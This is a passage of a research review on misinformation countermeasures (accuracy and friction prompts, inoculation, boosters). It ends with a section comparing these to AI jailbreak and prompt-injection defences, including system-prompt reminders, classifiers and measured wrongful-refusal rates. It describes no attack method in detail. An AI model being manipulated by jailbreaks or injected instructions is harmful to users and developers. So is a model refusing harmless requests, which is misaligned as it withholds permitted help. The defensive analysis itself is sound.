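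Testing people straight after treatment also makes both approaches look good, because the lesson is fresh in their minds and they have had no time to get used to the prompt. Suppose each approach raises discernment by 0.05 on the day. A month later, people who had the lesson might retain a gain of 0.03 or have forgotten the lesson entirely. People who saw a single prompt would probably show no gain, while people who saw one every day might still benefit or might have learned to ignore it. The same-day result is compatible with all of these outcomes.

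To compare how long the effects of each approach last, researchers would have to test people again weeks later, with some still receiving prompts and others receiving nothing further.

### The 2025 consensus statement

In October 2025 APA published a consensus statement by seven psychologists and communication researchers on health misinformation. They reviewed debunking, inoculation and other forms of "prebunking" (countering misinformation before people encounter it), literacy teaching, and nudges such as accuracy prompts. They suggested that changing platforms, for example their recommendation algorithms, might work better than any of these. But they focused on measures aimed at individuals, which raise fewer concerns about free expression and depend less on technology companies.

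The statement mainly advises using prebunking as the first line of defence, with regular boosters, and correcting false claims often and repeatedly. None of its eight recommendations is for platforms to use accuracy prompts. It describes their effect as small and the replications as mixed, and warns that nudges seem to become weaker as people see more of them. It also notes that nudges are easy to add to social media.

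The statement cites uneven evidence on how long effects last. One study found that a correction was still partly effective after two years, though people generally forget corrections over time. The effects of digital literacy teaching lasted three weeks but then faded. The effects of inoculation lasted at least a week, and longer with boosters. These figures come from different studies with different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The statement gives the same reason for why studies of literacy teaching are hard to compare.

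The evidence in the statement doesn't fully support its preference for prebunking over prompts. It cites a review in which prebunking had larger effects than debunking on belief in conspiracy theories, but that review didn't compare prebunking with prompts. The statement says that the few field studies of prebunking had not measured whether people shared less misinformation. Lin and co-authors had measured this for accuracy prompts, but the statement doesn't discuss their experiments. It also omits the adversarial collaboration that found prompts improved discernment among conservatives. It describes the earlier Twitter experiment as a nudge to share news from better sources, but the message only asked users to rate one headline.

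Several of the statement's authors developed or tested interventions that it reviews. Sander van der Linden, the lead editor, and Jon Roozenbeek developed inoculation games and videos. They had also disputed claims about accuracy prompts made by Pennycook and Rand, who did not co-author the statement. Fazio had tested asking people to pause and consider whether a headline was true, and Dolores Albarracín had written meta-analyses of corrections.

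The statement may still be right, since the people who know a field best have usually worked in it. The seven authors had to agree unanimously on every recommendation, and APA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which funded the work, provided anonymous reviews. But unanimity is weaker evidence when the researchers most likely to object are not among the authors.

The statement also acknowledges that researchers had yet to compare these interventions with one another, alone or in combination. The megastudy by Fazio and colleagues provides one such comparison in a survey. APA's council had adopted the recommendations in February 2024, long before publication. The statement calls for large trials in real-world settings and for platforms to give researchers the data they need. An outside team could not have run the Facebook experiment without Meta's staff and records.

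## Prompts that slow down sharing and posting

Meta's accuracy prompts appeared as adverts, so Facebook users could scroll past them. A friction prompt is harder to avoid because people have to get past it before they can share or post.

Many friction prompts apply to every post, so platforms can use them without fact-checkers. For the same reason, they may reduce the sharing of true stories as much as false ones.

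### Effort, habit or time to think

An extra step before sharing may work by adding effort. People would then stop sharing the posts they care about least, true or false, for as long as the step remains. If the step instead works by interrupting a habit, it should mainly affect people who share a lot, and the effect should fade as they get used to it. Or it may give people time to think, which should reduce the sharing of false posts more than true ones, as long as people can tell them apart.

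Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to an extra tap, a blank five-second wait or a question about the story, then counting true and false shares over several weeks. If the tap reduced both equally, effort would be the likely cause. If the wait reduced only false shares, people were probably using the time to think. A drop that disappeared within weeks among heavy sharers would point to habit.

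*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that made part of this comparison during the 2022 American midterm election campaign. The researchers showed 3,501 Twitter users two true and two false political tweets, one of which claimed that the Supreme Court had just voted to ban condoms. Participants could share one of the tweets or none. The researchers randomly assigned them to make that choice immediately or after one of four extra steps.

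| Step before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Extra click to confirm | 3.6 points lower | No effect |
| Warning that a lot of false news is circulating | 11.5 points lower | 8.1 points higher |
| Offer of fact-checks on the false tweets | 13.6 points lower | 7.8 points lower |
| Rating the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets | 14.1 points lower | No effect |

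The researchers then fitted a model in which people weigh their reputation for being well informed against their wish to promote their party. Extra effort makes them share less of everything, while greater concern for reputation shifts their sharing from false tweets to true ones. In this model, these two factors explained nearly all the differences in the table, and changes in beliefs about the tweets explained very little. Even the extra click seemed to make people think slightly more about their reputation.

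The experiment probably makes the warning look more effective than it would be in a real feed. Participants could share only one tweet, so someone who decided against a false one might have chosen a true one instead. On Twitter, people decide about each tweet separately, so rejecting a false one wouldn't lead them to share more true ones.

The percentages also count people's first choice in the survey. In the group with no extra step, 57.7% chose a tweet, but only 11.3% completed every step needed to post it. Some of the others may never have meant to post it, but the drop fits an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) found that each additional click substantially reduced the sharing of false statements on Facebook. That experiment's finding covers only false statements, so it doesn't show whether extra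 clicks also reduce the sharing of true ones.

### Twitter's changes to retweeting

In June 2020, Twitter began testing a prompt for people about to retweet an article they had not opened. The Publisher Newsletter reported at the time that the prompt asked whether they would like to read it first, and that opening the link counted as reading it. That September, Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. It also said that some people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but gave no figure.

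These are the company's own numbers, and they measure clicks on links, not whether people read the articles or shared fewer false stories. Someone who opens a well-made false article may come away more convinced by it.

Twitter made a larger change on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election. When users pressed the retweet button, Twitter showed them a box inviting them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". They could still retweet without commenting, but it took one more tap. Twitter hoped the prompt would make people think about what they were sharing.

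In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) measured the effect from outside the company, using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average just after the change. Although the change was meant to slow misinformation, retweets of outlets that independent raters had classed as less factual did not fall more than those of other outlets, and may have fallen slightly less.

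The fall was also larger for left-wing outlets, at about 20%, than for right-wing ones, at 5%. If each side had 500 retweets before the change, the left would have 400 afterwards and the right 475, which would raise the right's share from 50% to 54%. Twitter had not singled out either side. The researchers found that conservative users changed their behaviour less in response to the new screen.

Twitter changed the button for everyone at once, so there was no control group, and the weeks around an election are unusual. Ershov and Morales tested and rejected other explanations, including bots, the tone of the tweets and the outlets' own criticism of technology companies. They also looked at tweets by college football teams, which have little to do with the election. Teams from mainly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic ones, which supports the view that the difference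 came from the users rather than the news. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, again more for liberal outlets.

Twitter reversed the change in December 2020. It said that people had used quote tweets more, but that 45% of these contained only a single word of agreement and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Retweets and quote tweets combined had fallen by 20%. By the company's account, the extra box had reduced sharing without prompting much thought, as the effort explanation predicts.

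### Unverified videos and forwarded messages

TikTok's prompt, introduced in February 2021, applies only to videos whose claims fact-checkers have reviewed but can't confirm. TikTok puts a banner on these videos, and anyone who tries to share one sees a reminder that it contains unverified content and must choose whether to cancel or share it anyway. In TikTok's tests, viewers shared such videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less.

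These are also company figures, and they don't separate the prompt's effect from the banner's because the test combined the two. The prompt doesn't affect other videos, but that precision comes from the fact-checkers' reviews rather than the friction, so a false video they haven't reviewed spreads as easily as before.

WhatsApp encrypts messages and can't read them, so it limits forwarding according to how many times a message has already been shared. In 2018 it capped forwarding at 20 chats at a time, or five in India, where mobs had killed people over rumours spread on the app. It made the limit five worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded at least five times.

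A modest limit on forwarding can have a large effect because each copy of a message can be forwarded again. Suppose one recipient in ten forwards a message to as many chats as the app allows, and each chat has one other person. With a limit of 20, each copy leads to two more on average and the message keeps spreading, while with a limit of five, each leads to an average of half a copy and the message dies out. Group chats weaken this effect. If every chat had 20 other people, even a limit of one chat would produce an average of two new recipients for each existing one.

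WhatsApp says that its earlier limits cut forwarding worldwide by 25% and that its 2020 limit cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. The limit applies equally to rumours and useful public information. Of all the platform measures, it comes closest to working only by adding effort, because it doesn't prompt people to think. A determined sender can still repeat the action for another chat.

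### Reconsidering an offensive reply

The best evidence on platform friction concerns insults rather than false news. Twitter first tested a prompt on offensive replies in May 2020, paused it over the election and relaunched it in February 2021, according to Social Media Today. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the relaunched version. Twitter funded the trial, and all three researchers worked for the company at the time.

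The trial ran for six weeks and covered 219,052 people who had written a reply in English that Twitter's software scored as likely to be offensive. When a randomly chosen half of them pressed "Reply", a prompt showed them their message and let them post, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt. Before the trial, human reviewers judged 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt and considered 95% of them toxic.

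| What happened to 100 prompted replies | Number |
|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69 |
| Edited, but no less offensive | 14 |
| Edited to be less offensive | 8 |
| Withdrawn | 9 |

According to MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021), Twitter said when it launched the prompt for all English-language accounts in May 2021 that 34% of people who saw it had revised their reply or decided not to send it. In the trial the figure was 31%, but people dropped or softened only 17 of every 100 replies. Many people who edited a reply merely put asterisks in a swear word, abbreviated it or changed nothing of substance, and a few added another insult. The split between milder and equally offensive edits is approximate because it comes from a sample of 100.

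Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a fall of 6.4%. The total number of replies, about 200 per person, did not change significantly. Unlike the retweet change, this prompt was selective, because software picked out the replies that would trigger it.

By a rough estimate from the paper's figures, about three-quarters of the fall in offensive replies came at the moment of the prompt, and a quarter came from people attempting fewer of them. The prompted group wrote an average of 1.94 replies each that triggered the prompt. They withdrew some of these and made others inoffensive, which removed about 0.3 offensive replies per person. They also wrote about 0.12 fewer such replies each than the control group.

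Katsaros and colleagues treat that last quarter as a sign of lasting change. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply during the trial, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth, according to the paper's table (its discussion gives 20%). Twitter also claimed at the launch that people wrote 11% fewer offensive replies after their first prompt.

The prompt was still running throughout the trial, so someone who held back a second insult may have expected to see it again. They may also have had less to respond to, since withdrawing the first reply can end a quarrel. Replies to prompted tweets were slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9% compared with 3.1%. The same software triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies, so people who learned to disguise a swear word could have looked more polite than they were.

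The response also weakened with repetition. People withdrew 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, while the share they posted unchanged rose. This resembles the habituation researchers have found with security warnings, although some people may have decided that they meant what they wrote. The decline affected a minority of participants, since 63% wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt. The first prompt worked about as well on people who went on to write five or more offensive replies as on those who wrote just one. Katsaros and colleagues conclude that platforms should keep changing the prompt's wording and design.

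### Making people explain, and appealing to bystanders

Lisa Fazio tested a more demanding pause in 2020, before most of the platform measures. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, about 500 people said how likely they were to share true and false political headlines. Some first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false. This made them less willing to share the false headlines but did not change their willingness to share the true ones.

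Thinking about the headline explains this result better than effort does. Participants had to write an explanation whether or not they wanted to share the headline, so refusing to share it saved them no work. Guriev and colleagues found the same pattern when people rated the tweets before choosing. In Vanderbilt University's *Researchers say this simple trick could stop the spread of misinformation* (2020), Fazio suggests that a pause helps people resist an initial urge to share, and that platforms should encourage one. A gift from Facebook Research funded the study.

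The pause worked less well on headlines that people had seen earlier in the experiment, which is a drawback because a successful rumour reaches many people more than once. The study also measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, and few users would write an explanation every time they wanted to share something. The platforms' prompts are much quicker, but they leave out the explanation that seems to have made Fazio's pause selective.

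A forceful message can reduce the sharing of false news, though not selectively. In *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024) drew on research showing that bystanders often fail to help in an emergency because each expects someone else to act. The usual advice is to single out one person and tell them exactly what to do. The researchers told people that misinformation was a serious problem, that "you have the power to make a difference" and that they should call out fake news when they saw it.

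Three experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk tested the message. In the first, with 2,971 people, the message lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The next two added a true post and 12 ordinary viral posts that fact-checkers had not examined, such as a Peanuts cartoon. The last experiment also included an accuracy prompt.

| Message | False posts | True post | Unchecked posts |
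|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander appeal, 2,481 people in the experiment | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Bystander appeal, 4,900 people in the experiment | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy prompt, same 4,900-person experiment | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | about −0.05 (not significant) |

The appeal clearly reduced false sharing more than the accuracy prompt did. But sharing of the true post also fell. In one experiment it fell by almost as much as false sharing, so sharing discernment rose by 0.04 points. In the other it fell by more, so discernment fell by 0.04 points. Neither is a real change. Porter and colleagues describe the effect on discernment as positive because they defined discernment only by willingness to share false posts.

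The only true post was a story about Southwest Airlines dropping a plan to dismiss staff who refused a COVID-19 vaccine, so the result might differ with other stories. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible. The message presents sharing as a risk and not sharing as safe, so people who are unsure about a post have a reason not to share it. In the largest experiment, even an unrelated news article used as a placebo made people less willing to share unchecked posts. Having to read any text beforehand may slightly reduce sharing.

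This pattern helps reconcile two reviews that seem to disagree about friction. Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) reviewed 155 studies for the US Agency for International Development in *Interventions to Counter Misinformation* and judged friction effective at helping people tell true information from false. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which rates platform designs by the evidence for them, listed friction only as an emerging idea. It knew of one study of Twitter's retweet change and none of other kinds of friction for questionable news. Blair and colleagues define friction as measures that encourage people to slow down and consider the information. Fazio's task encourages both, while an extra tap or a forwarding limit may only slow people down.

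### Adding a lesson to the pause

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) explores combining friction, an extra step before sharing, with teaching. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many artificial users follow simple rules for reading and sharing posts. In the simulation, friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality, but a small amount of friction combined with learning to recognise quality improved the average significantly. The paper proposes a field experiment in which the extra step is a short quiz on the platform's rules.

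The modellers built learning into the simulation, so it doesn't show whether real people would learn from a quiz that delays them. The hospital employees who quickly closed their phishing lessons are a reason to doubt that they would. A quiz that users must pass before sharing would at least hold their attention, but it would take more effort, and some would give up on sharing true posts.

Guriev and colleagues used a model to estimate what lasting digital-literacy training might achieve. In the model, raising the proportion of well-informed people from 4% to 6% increased the sharing of true tweets by 13.1 percentage points and reduced the sharing of false ones by 6.6. Most of the effect came from people expecting that better-informed followers would notice a false tweet and think less of them. None of the participants received any training, so the estimate depends entirely on how well the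 model describes why people share.

No experiment described here shows that a friction prompt changed behaviour after it was removed. Fazio and Guriev's group each measured sharing in the same session as the pause. Porter and colleagues did no follow-up and expect the effect of their message to shrink with time. Twitter's trial lasted six weeks, but the prompt stayed in place throughout. Twitter could have tested for learning by switching off the prompt for a random half of the people who had been seeing it. Twitter ended its retweet change in December 2020, but this is a weaker test because the election campaign had also ended.

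### Why platforms keep or drop prompts

WhatsApp's forwarding limits have lasted longest. The company has kept them since 2018 and tightened them in 2022, when it began allowing users to send an already forwarded message to only one group chat at a time. It says the limits help keep the app a place for private conversation, which gives it a reason for them apart from misinformation.

Twitter defended its reply prompt by arguing that removing offensive posts comes too late and that it would be better if people never posted them. The prompt also suited the company's business, because people wrote as many replies as before. By contrast, the retweet change reduced all sharing by a fifth and lasted only eight weeks. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* argues that platforms would probably hesitate to adopt any measure that reduces other activity along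 with misinformation. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a public one, to prefer selective prompts.

Outsiders can't easily check which prompts are still running. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* criticizes platforms for revealing little about how they test and introduce these measures, and the Prosocial Design Network assumes that companies have unpublished results. Twitter's trial is a rare exception, but it took place before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so it is a poor guide to what users of X, as the platform is now called, see in 2026.

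## Inoculation against manipulation and how long it lasts

Inoculation is supposed to keep working for weeks after a single short lesson, whereas no one has shown that a friction prompt keeps working after a platform switches it off.

### From vaccines to videos and games

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. As van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton (2020) explain in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, a vaccine often contains a virus too weak to make someone ill but strong enough to trigger the body's defences. Similarly, a psychological inoculation presents a misleading argument along with a refutation, which makes the argument too weak to change anyone's mind.

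A lesson usually begins with a warning that someone may try to mislead the audience, which should make them want to resist. It then presents the weakened argument and refutes it. In one study, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change and gave them facts to refute the misleading claims. This partly protected them when they later saw the full-strength misinformation. Some lessons add practice, usually in a game.

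A lesson about one claim does little to protect people against the next rumour, so researchers have increasingly taught the techniques that many false stories share. Like accuracy prompts, these lessons don't require a platform to decide which claims are true. But they seem to be weaker than lessons on particular content, which had larger effects in a meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*.

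The best-known lessons on manipulation techniques are five short animated videos that psychologists designed with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The video on emotional language, which lasts under two minutes, warns viewers that people online may try to manipulate them, explains how emotional wording provokes fear or outrage, and gives harmless examples. The others cover incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of their argument. The examples are humorous and non-political so that neither political side feels accused. The example of incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

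In the game Bad News, players create and spread fake news on an imitation of Twitter. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) lists the six techniques they learn: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling to provoke outrage. Players use the techniques themselves instead of only seeing them, as they would in a video.

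### Recognising a technique

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested each inoculation video on more than 1,000 Americans. Half watched it and half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative or a neutral version.

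The table shows how much better the trained group was at separating manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.11 (not significant) |
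| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 |

On average, the effect on sharing was a third as large as the effect on recognition. It may be even smaller in everyday use, because participants rated how manipulative each post was just before they said whether they would share it. To check for this, the researchers varied the order of the questions in a sixth study of 1,068 people, and the video still worked when the sharing question came first. But participants answered the same questions about ten posts, so after the first post they all knew they would be asked about manipulation.

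The sharing measure also counts posts that use a manipulative technique, whether or not their claims are false. Someone who avoids emotional posts will pass over some true stories about disasters and may still share a false claim written in sober language. Recognising a technique can therefore help people share less misinformation, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where 967,347 Americans watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers a single question asking them to name the technique in a headline such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." It also put the same questions to similar users who hadn't seen a video. Across both groups, 22,632 people answered, and the video viewers did so a median of 18.4 hours after watching.

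Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that recognition improved by about 5%. The effect size they report implies at most four or five extra correct answers per 100 people, and it falls just below the smallest effect they had decided beforehand was worth detecting. The false-dichotomy video accounted for most of the gain. Each view cost about five cents, so an extra correct answer cost a little over a dollar. The videos were cheap and were tested among ordinary distractions, but every headline in the test used a manipulation technique, so viewers would also have scored better if they had just become more likely to call any headline manipulative.

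Google has since run much larger campaigns of this kind, which it calls prebunking, in Central and Eastern Europe and in Germany. The German campaign reached 21 million people and drew over 42 million views. Its evaluation also asked people directly about techniques, so it can't show whether they shared less misinformation.

### Whether people use the lesson unprompted

People scrolling a real feed aren't asked whether each post is manipulative. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, therefore put the emotional-language video into a simulated feed, where participants could scroll, like and share as they normally would. Partway through, participants had to watch either that video or an unrelated one. The four experiments, with 3,832 people in total, differed mainly in what the feed contained.

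| Posts in the feed | Effect of the lesson on sharing emotional or manipulative posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | None |
| Invented posts using all five techniques, with neutral versions | None |
| Invented posts about emotional manipulation only, with neutral versions | Fell by 0.16 standard deviations |

The real tweets are an imperfect test because an angry tweet about a genuine injustice isn't manipulation, and someone who understood the lesson perfectly might still share it. That explanation fits the third feed less well, because its posts came from the 2022 study and included clear examples of emotional manipulation. The lesson reduced sharing only when the whole feed was about the technique people had just learned, which probably kept it in mind.

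Pennycook, one of the researchers, developed accuracy prompts, which compete with inoculation for adoption by platforms. But his team preregistered all the experiments and used the same video, so his interest in a competing method is a poor explanation for the result. The simulated feed also gave the video a fairly good chance to work, since participants could not skip it and saw the posts within minutes.

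The developers' own Twitter campaigns also showed no effect on real sharing, but they reached too few of the targeted users to settle the question. In the first campaign, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues targeted some users with the emotional-language video and others with an unrelated one. In both groups, 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites. A follow-up survey found no improvement in spotting manipulation either, but only 68 people gave valid answers.

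Other trials are more favourable. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Both inoculation and labels marking posts as false reduced engagement with the misinformation, and inoculation reduced it more. This is a rare direct comparison of a lesson with a warning, but it tested people soon after the lesson, when training should work best. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, also found an effect on sharing, though they measured stated intentions. The five-month effect on Instagram that van der Linden's team reported in 2026 is far longer than most earlier experiments would suggest. Inoculation's developers helped to run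 both the vaccine and Instagram trials, so an independent replication of the Instagram result would be especially valuable.

### When a test is also a lesson

When people are tested immediately after a lesson and again some weeks later to measure how long it lasts, the first test also gives them practice, because they have to recall the lesson and apply it. For example, an office worker who watches a video about emotional headlines and then rates ten posts has practised what the video taught. Someone who sees the same video as an advert gets no such practice, so retesting the office worker a month later will overstate how long the advert works.

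A control group doesn't solve this problem, because people who haven't had the lesson have nothing to practise. In a better design, researchers would test each person only once, choosing at random whether to do so on the first day or weeks later.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*. Participants played either Bad News or Tetris and rated the reliability of headlines before and after. In one experiment, the researchers kept testing them at intervals for three months. In another, they tested them just after the game and then not again for two months. The figures in the table come from the paper's supplement and are average reliability ratings of fake news, so lower is better.

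| Experiment and game | Before | Just after | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests, Bad News | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
| Regular tests, Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| No tests in between, Bad News | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| No tests in between, Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |

With regular tests, Bad News lowered the rating by 0.53 more than Tetris did, both just after the game and three months later. Without regular tests, the difference shrank from 0.43 to 0.15 in two months and was no longer significant. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments had different participants and only 110 people completed the second. In a third experiment, the researchers found that people were not simply remembering the headlines.

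Critics worry that such training makes people distrust everything. In both experiments, Bad News players rated real news about 0.4 points lower just after the game. But Maertens and colleagues consider their few real headlines an unreliable measure, and they cite another study in which ratings of real news rose.

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested whether an immediate test affects how long inoculation lasts. Some participants watched an inoculation video and rated posts right away, while others only watched the video. After 48 hours, the first group was better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones by 0.42 standard deviations, and the second group by only 0.01. A second study, with the game, gave very similar results.

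Each group had only about 120 people, so the study could have missed a remaining advantage of up to roughly 0.25 in the second group. It is still good evidence that a large share of the apparent durability in earlier research came from the testing itself. It also helps explain the weak YouTube result, since most of those viewers had no chance to practise before answering their single question.

Capewell and colleagues conclude that a lesson needs active practice to last, which is a problem for large campaigns because an advert shown before a music video provides none. A platform could add a short quiz, but fewer people would take part. The effects of training against phishing also fade within weeks or months, and surveys may overstate how long they last if they test people straight after the lesson, because the test itself is practice.

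### Memory and boosters

The protection may fade because people lose the motivation to resist as the sense of threat from the warning wears off, or because they forget what they learned. A booster should revive the sense of threat in the first case and repeat the content in the second.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans that tested which explanation was right. In the first, some people read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change that warned them about misleading claims. Participants then read a misleading petition and estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, which is 97%. Among people who hadn't read the message, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to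 80%. Among those who read the message immediately before the petition, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

The researchers also tested Bad News and a 30-second version of the emotional-language video. Some people received a booster after about nine days. The table shows the advantage over a control group in standard deviations.

| Lesson | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days, no booster | 29 days, with booster |
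|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Emotional-language video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The results for the text and the game are the most trustworthy evidence of how the effects fade, because each person who had the lesson took the follow-up test only once. About half of the text's effect was gone after eight days. If it had kept halving every eight days, only 0.06 would have remained after 29 days. The measured effect was 0.28, which suggests that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, as experiments on memory have found since the nineteenth century. The test was also easier after the text than after the other lessons, because the text stated the fact being tested.

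The video's effect seems to last best, but everyone in that experiment also took a test on the first day. When the researchers tested separate groups only once each, the effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks. About 60% of the people who began the longer video experiment dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

The video experiment compared three boosters. One repeated the original video, one warned of the threat without explaining any technique, and one explained the technique again without the warning. After 29 days, the advantage was 0.44 with the explanation alone, but only 0.25 with the repeat and 0.26 with the threat, hardly more than the 0.23 with no booster. The threat video also did not raise people's motivation to resist misinformation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long a lesson works depends largely on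 how well people remember it, and that motivation mainly helps them remember it.

The results do not fit this account perfectly. On a 12-question test of what people had learned, the repeated video raised scores by 0.66 points and the explanatory booster by 0.54. If memory were the whole explanation, the repeated video should have improved people's judgement just as much as the booster, but it barely did. Perhaps the test measured memory of details from the original video rather than the skill, or perhaps the new explanation taught people something that seeing the old one twice did not. The booster for the game likewise improved players' memory without significantly improving their judgement, although that experiment had only about 135 people per group.

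### Renewing the effect

Training meant to last resembles a scheduled reminder if an employer or platform has to renew it every few weeks. Each renewal costs money and reaches only those who are present, and people may tire of it. At the American price of five cents a view, showing a video once a month to the 21 million people reached by the German campaign would cost about $12.6 million a year. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test of reversibility, such training would look more like a nudge than a boost.

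Inoculation still differs from a reminder, because its content seems to matter. In phishing trials, a message without tips worked about as well as a lesson. But in the video experiment, the threat-only booster, the closest thing to a bare reminder, had almost no effect.

Defenders reply that vaccines need boosters too. Maertens and colleagues compare their boosters to those for COVID-19 and argue that people may forget more slowly if they receive enough psychological boosters. They concede that the comparison can mislead, because psychological inoculation protects people less than vaccines generally do and wears off sooner.

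The reply has some force, since a skill that fades without practice is still a skill. But whether the training is practical depends on whether later boosters last longer than earlier ones. If each booster worked for two weeks, people would need 26 a year. If the first worked for two weeks and each later one worked for twice as long as the one before, people would need boosters after 2, 6, 14 and 30 weeks, or four in the first year, and fewer after that. Memory research gives some reason to expect the second pattern, but Maertens and colleagues gave each person only one booster and followed them for a month, so their experiments can't show which pattern is right.

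## Safeguards while an AI model runs versus training that changes it

Inoculation aims to give people lasting resistance to manipulation. Developers of language models pursue the same goal when they train a model to resist it, and they also use safeguards similar to reminders and mail filters while the model runs.

AI models face two kinds of manipulation. Some users try to make a model break its developer's rules, such as by getting it to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Researchers call a successful method a jailbreak. Other attackers hide instructions in a web page, file or email that the model will process while working for someone else, a method researchers call prompt injection.

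| Defence | When it acts | Closest counterpart for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder added to the prompt | While the model runs | Accuracy prompt |
| Separate classifier | While the model runs | Mail filter |
| More reasoning before an answer | While the model runs | Having to explain a headline before sharing it |
| Training that changes the weights | Before release | Phishing or inoculation training |

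### Reminders

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed an early safeguard of this kind, which surrounds each user message with text reminding the chatbot to answer responsibly. The model's weights stay the same. Like an accuracy prompt, the reminder doesn't depend on what the message says, so it needs no detector, but it can help only if the model can already tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

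Chatbot makers now put such reminders in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports how the model behaved with and without the system prompt of the company's consumer chatbot. Anthropic switched off its other safeguards for these tests.

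| Test | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled well | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety conversations handled well | 84% | 100% |
| Election conversations handled well | 90% | 88% |

The system prompt cut harmful answers from about 53 to 5 per 1,000 harmful requests. It also caused about 3 wrongful refusals per 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics. If people send 100 of these harmless requests for every harmful one, the prompt causes about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. The small drop on elections is within the margin of error.

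This system prompt gives the model specific guidance as well as reminders. Before launch, for instance, Anthropic added wording that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective. The prompt is therefore closer to a list of tips than to a simple accuracy prompt, and it isn't clear from the test which part helped. A system prompt also protects only the products that include it. Anthropic encourages companies that build their own products on the model to add similar safeguards.

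### Classifiers that screen messages and answers

A classifier is a separate AI model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of each kind, varied the language and style, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off if the predicted danger passes a threshold.

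Like a mail filter, the classifier stops the text whatever the protected model would have done with it.

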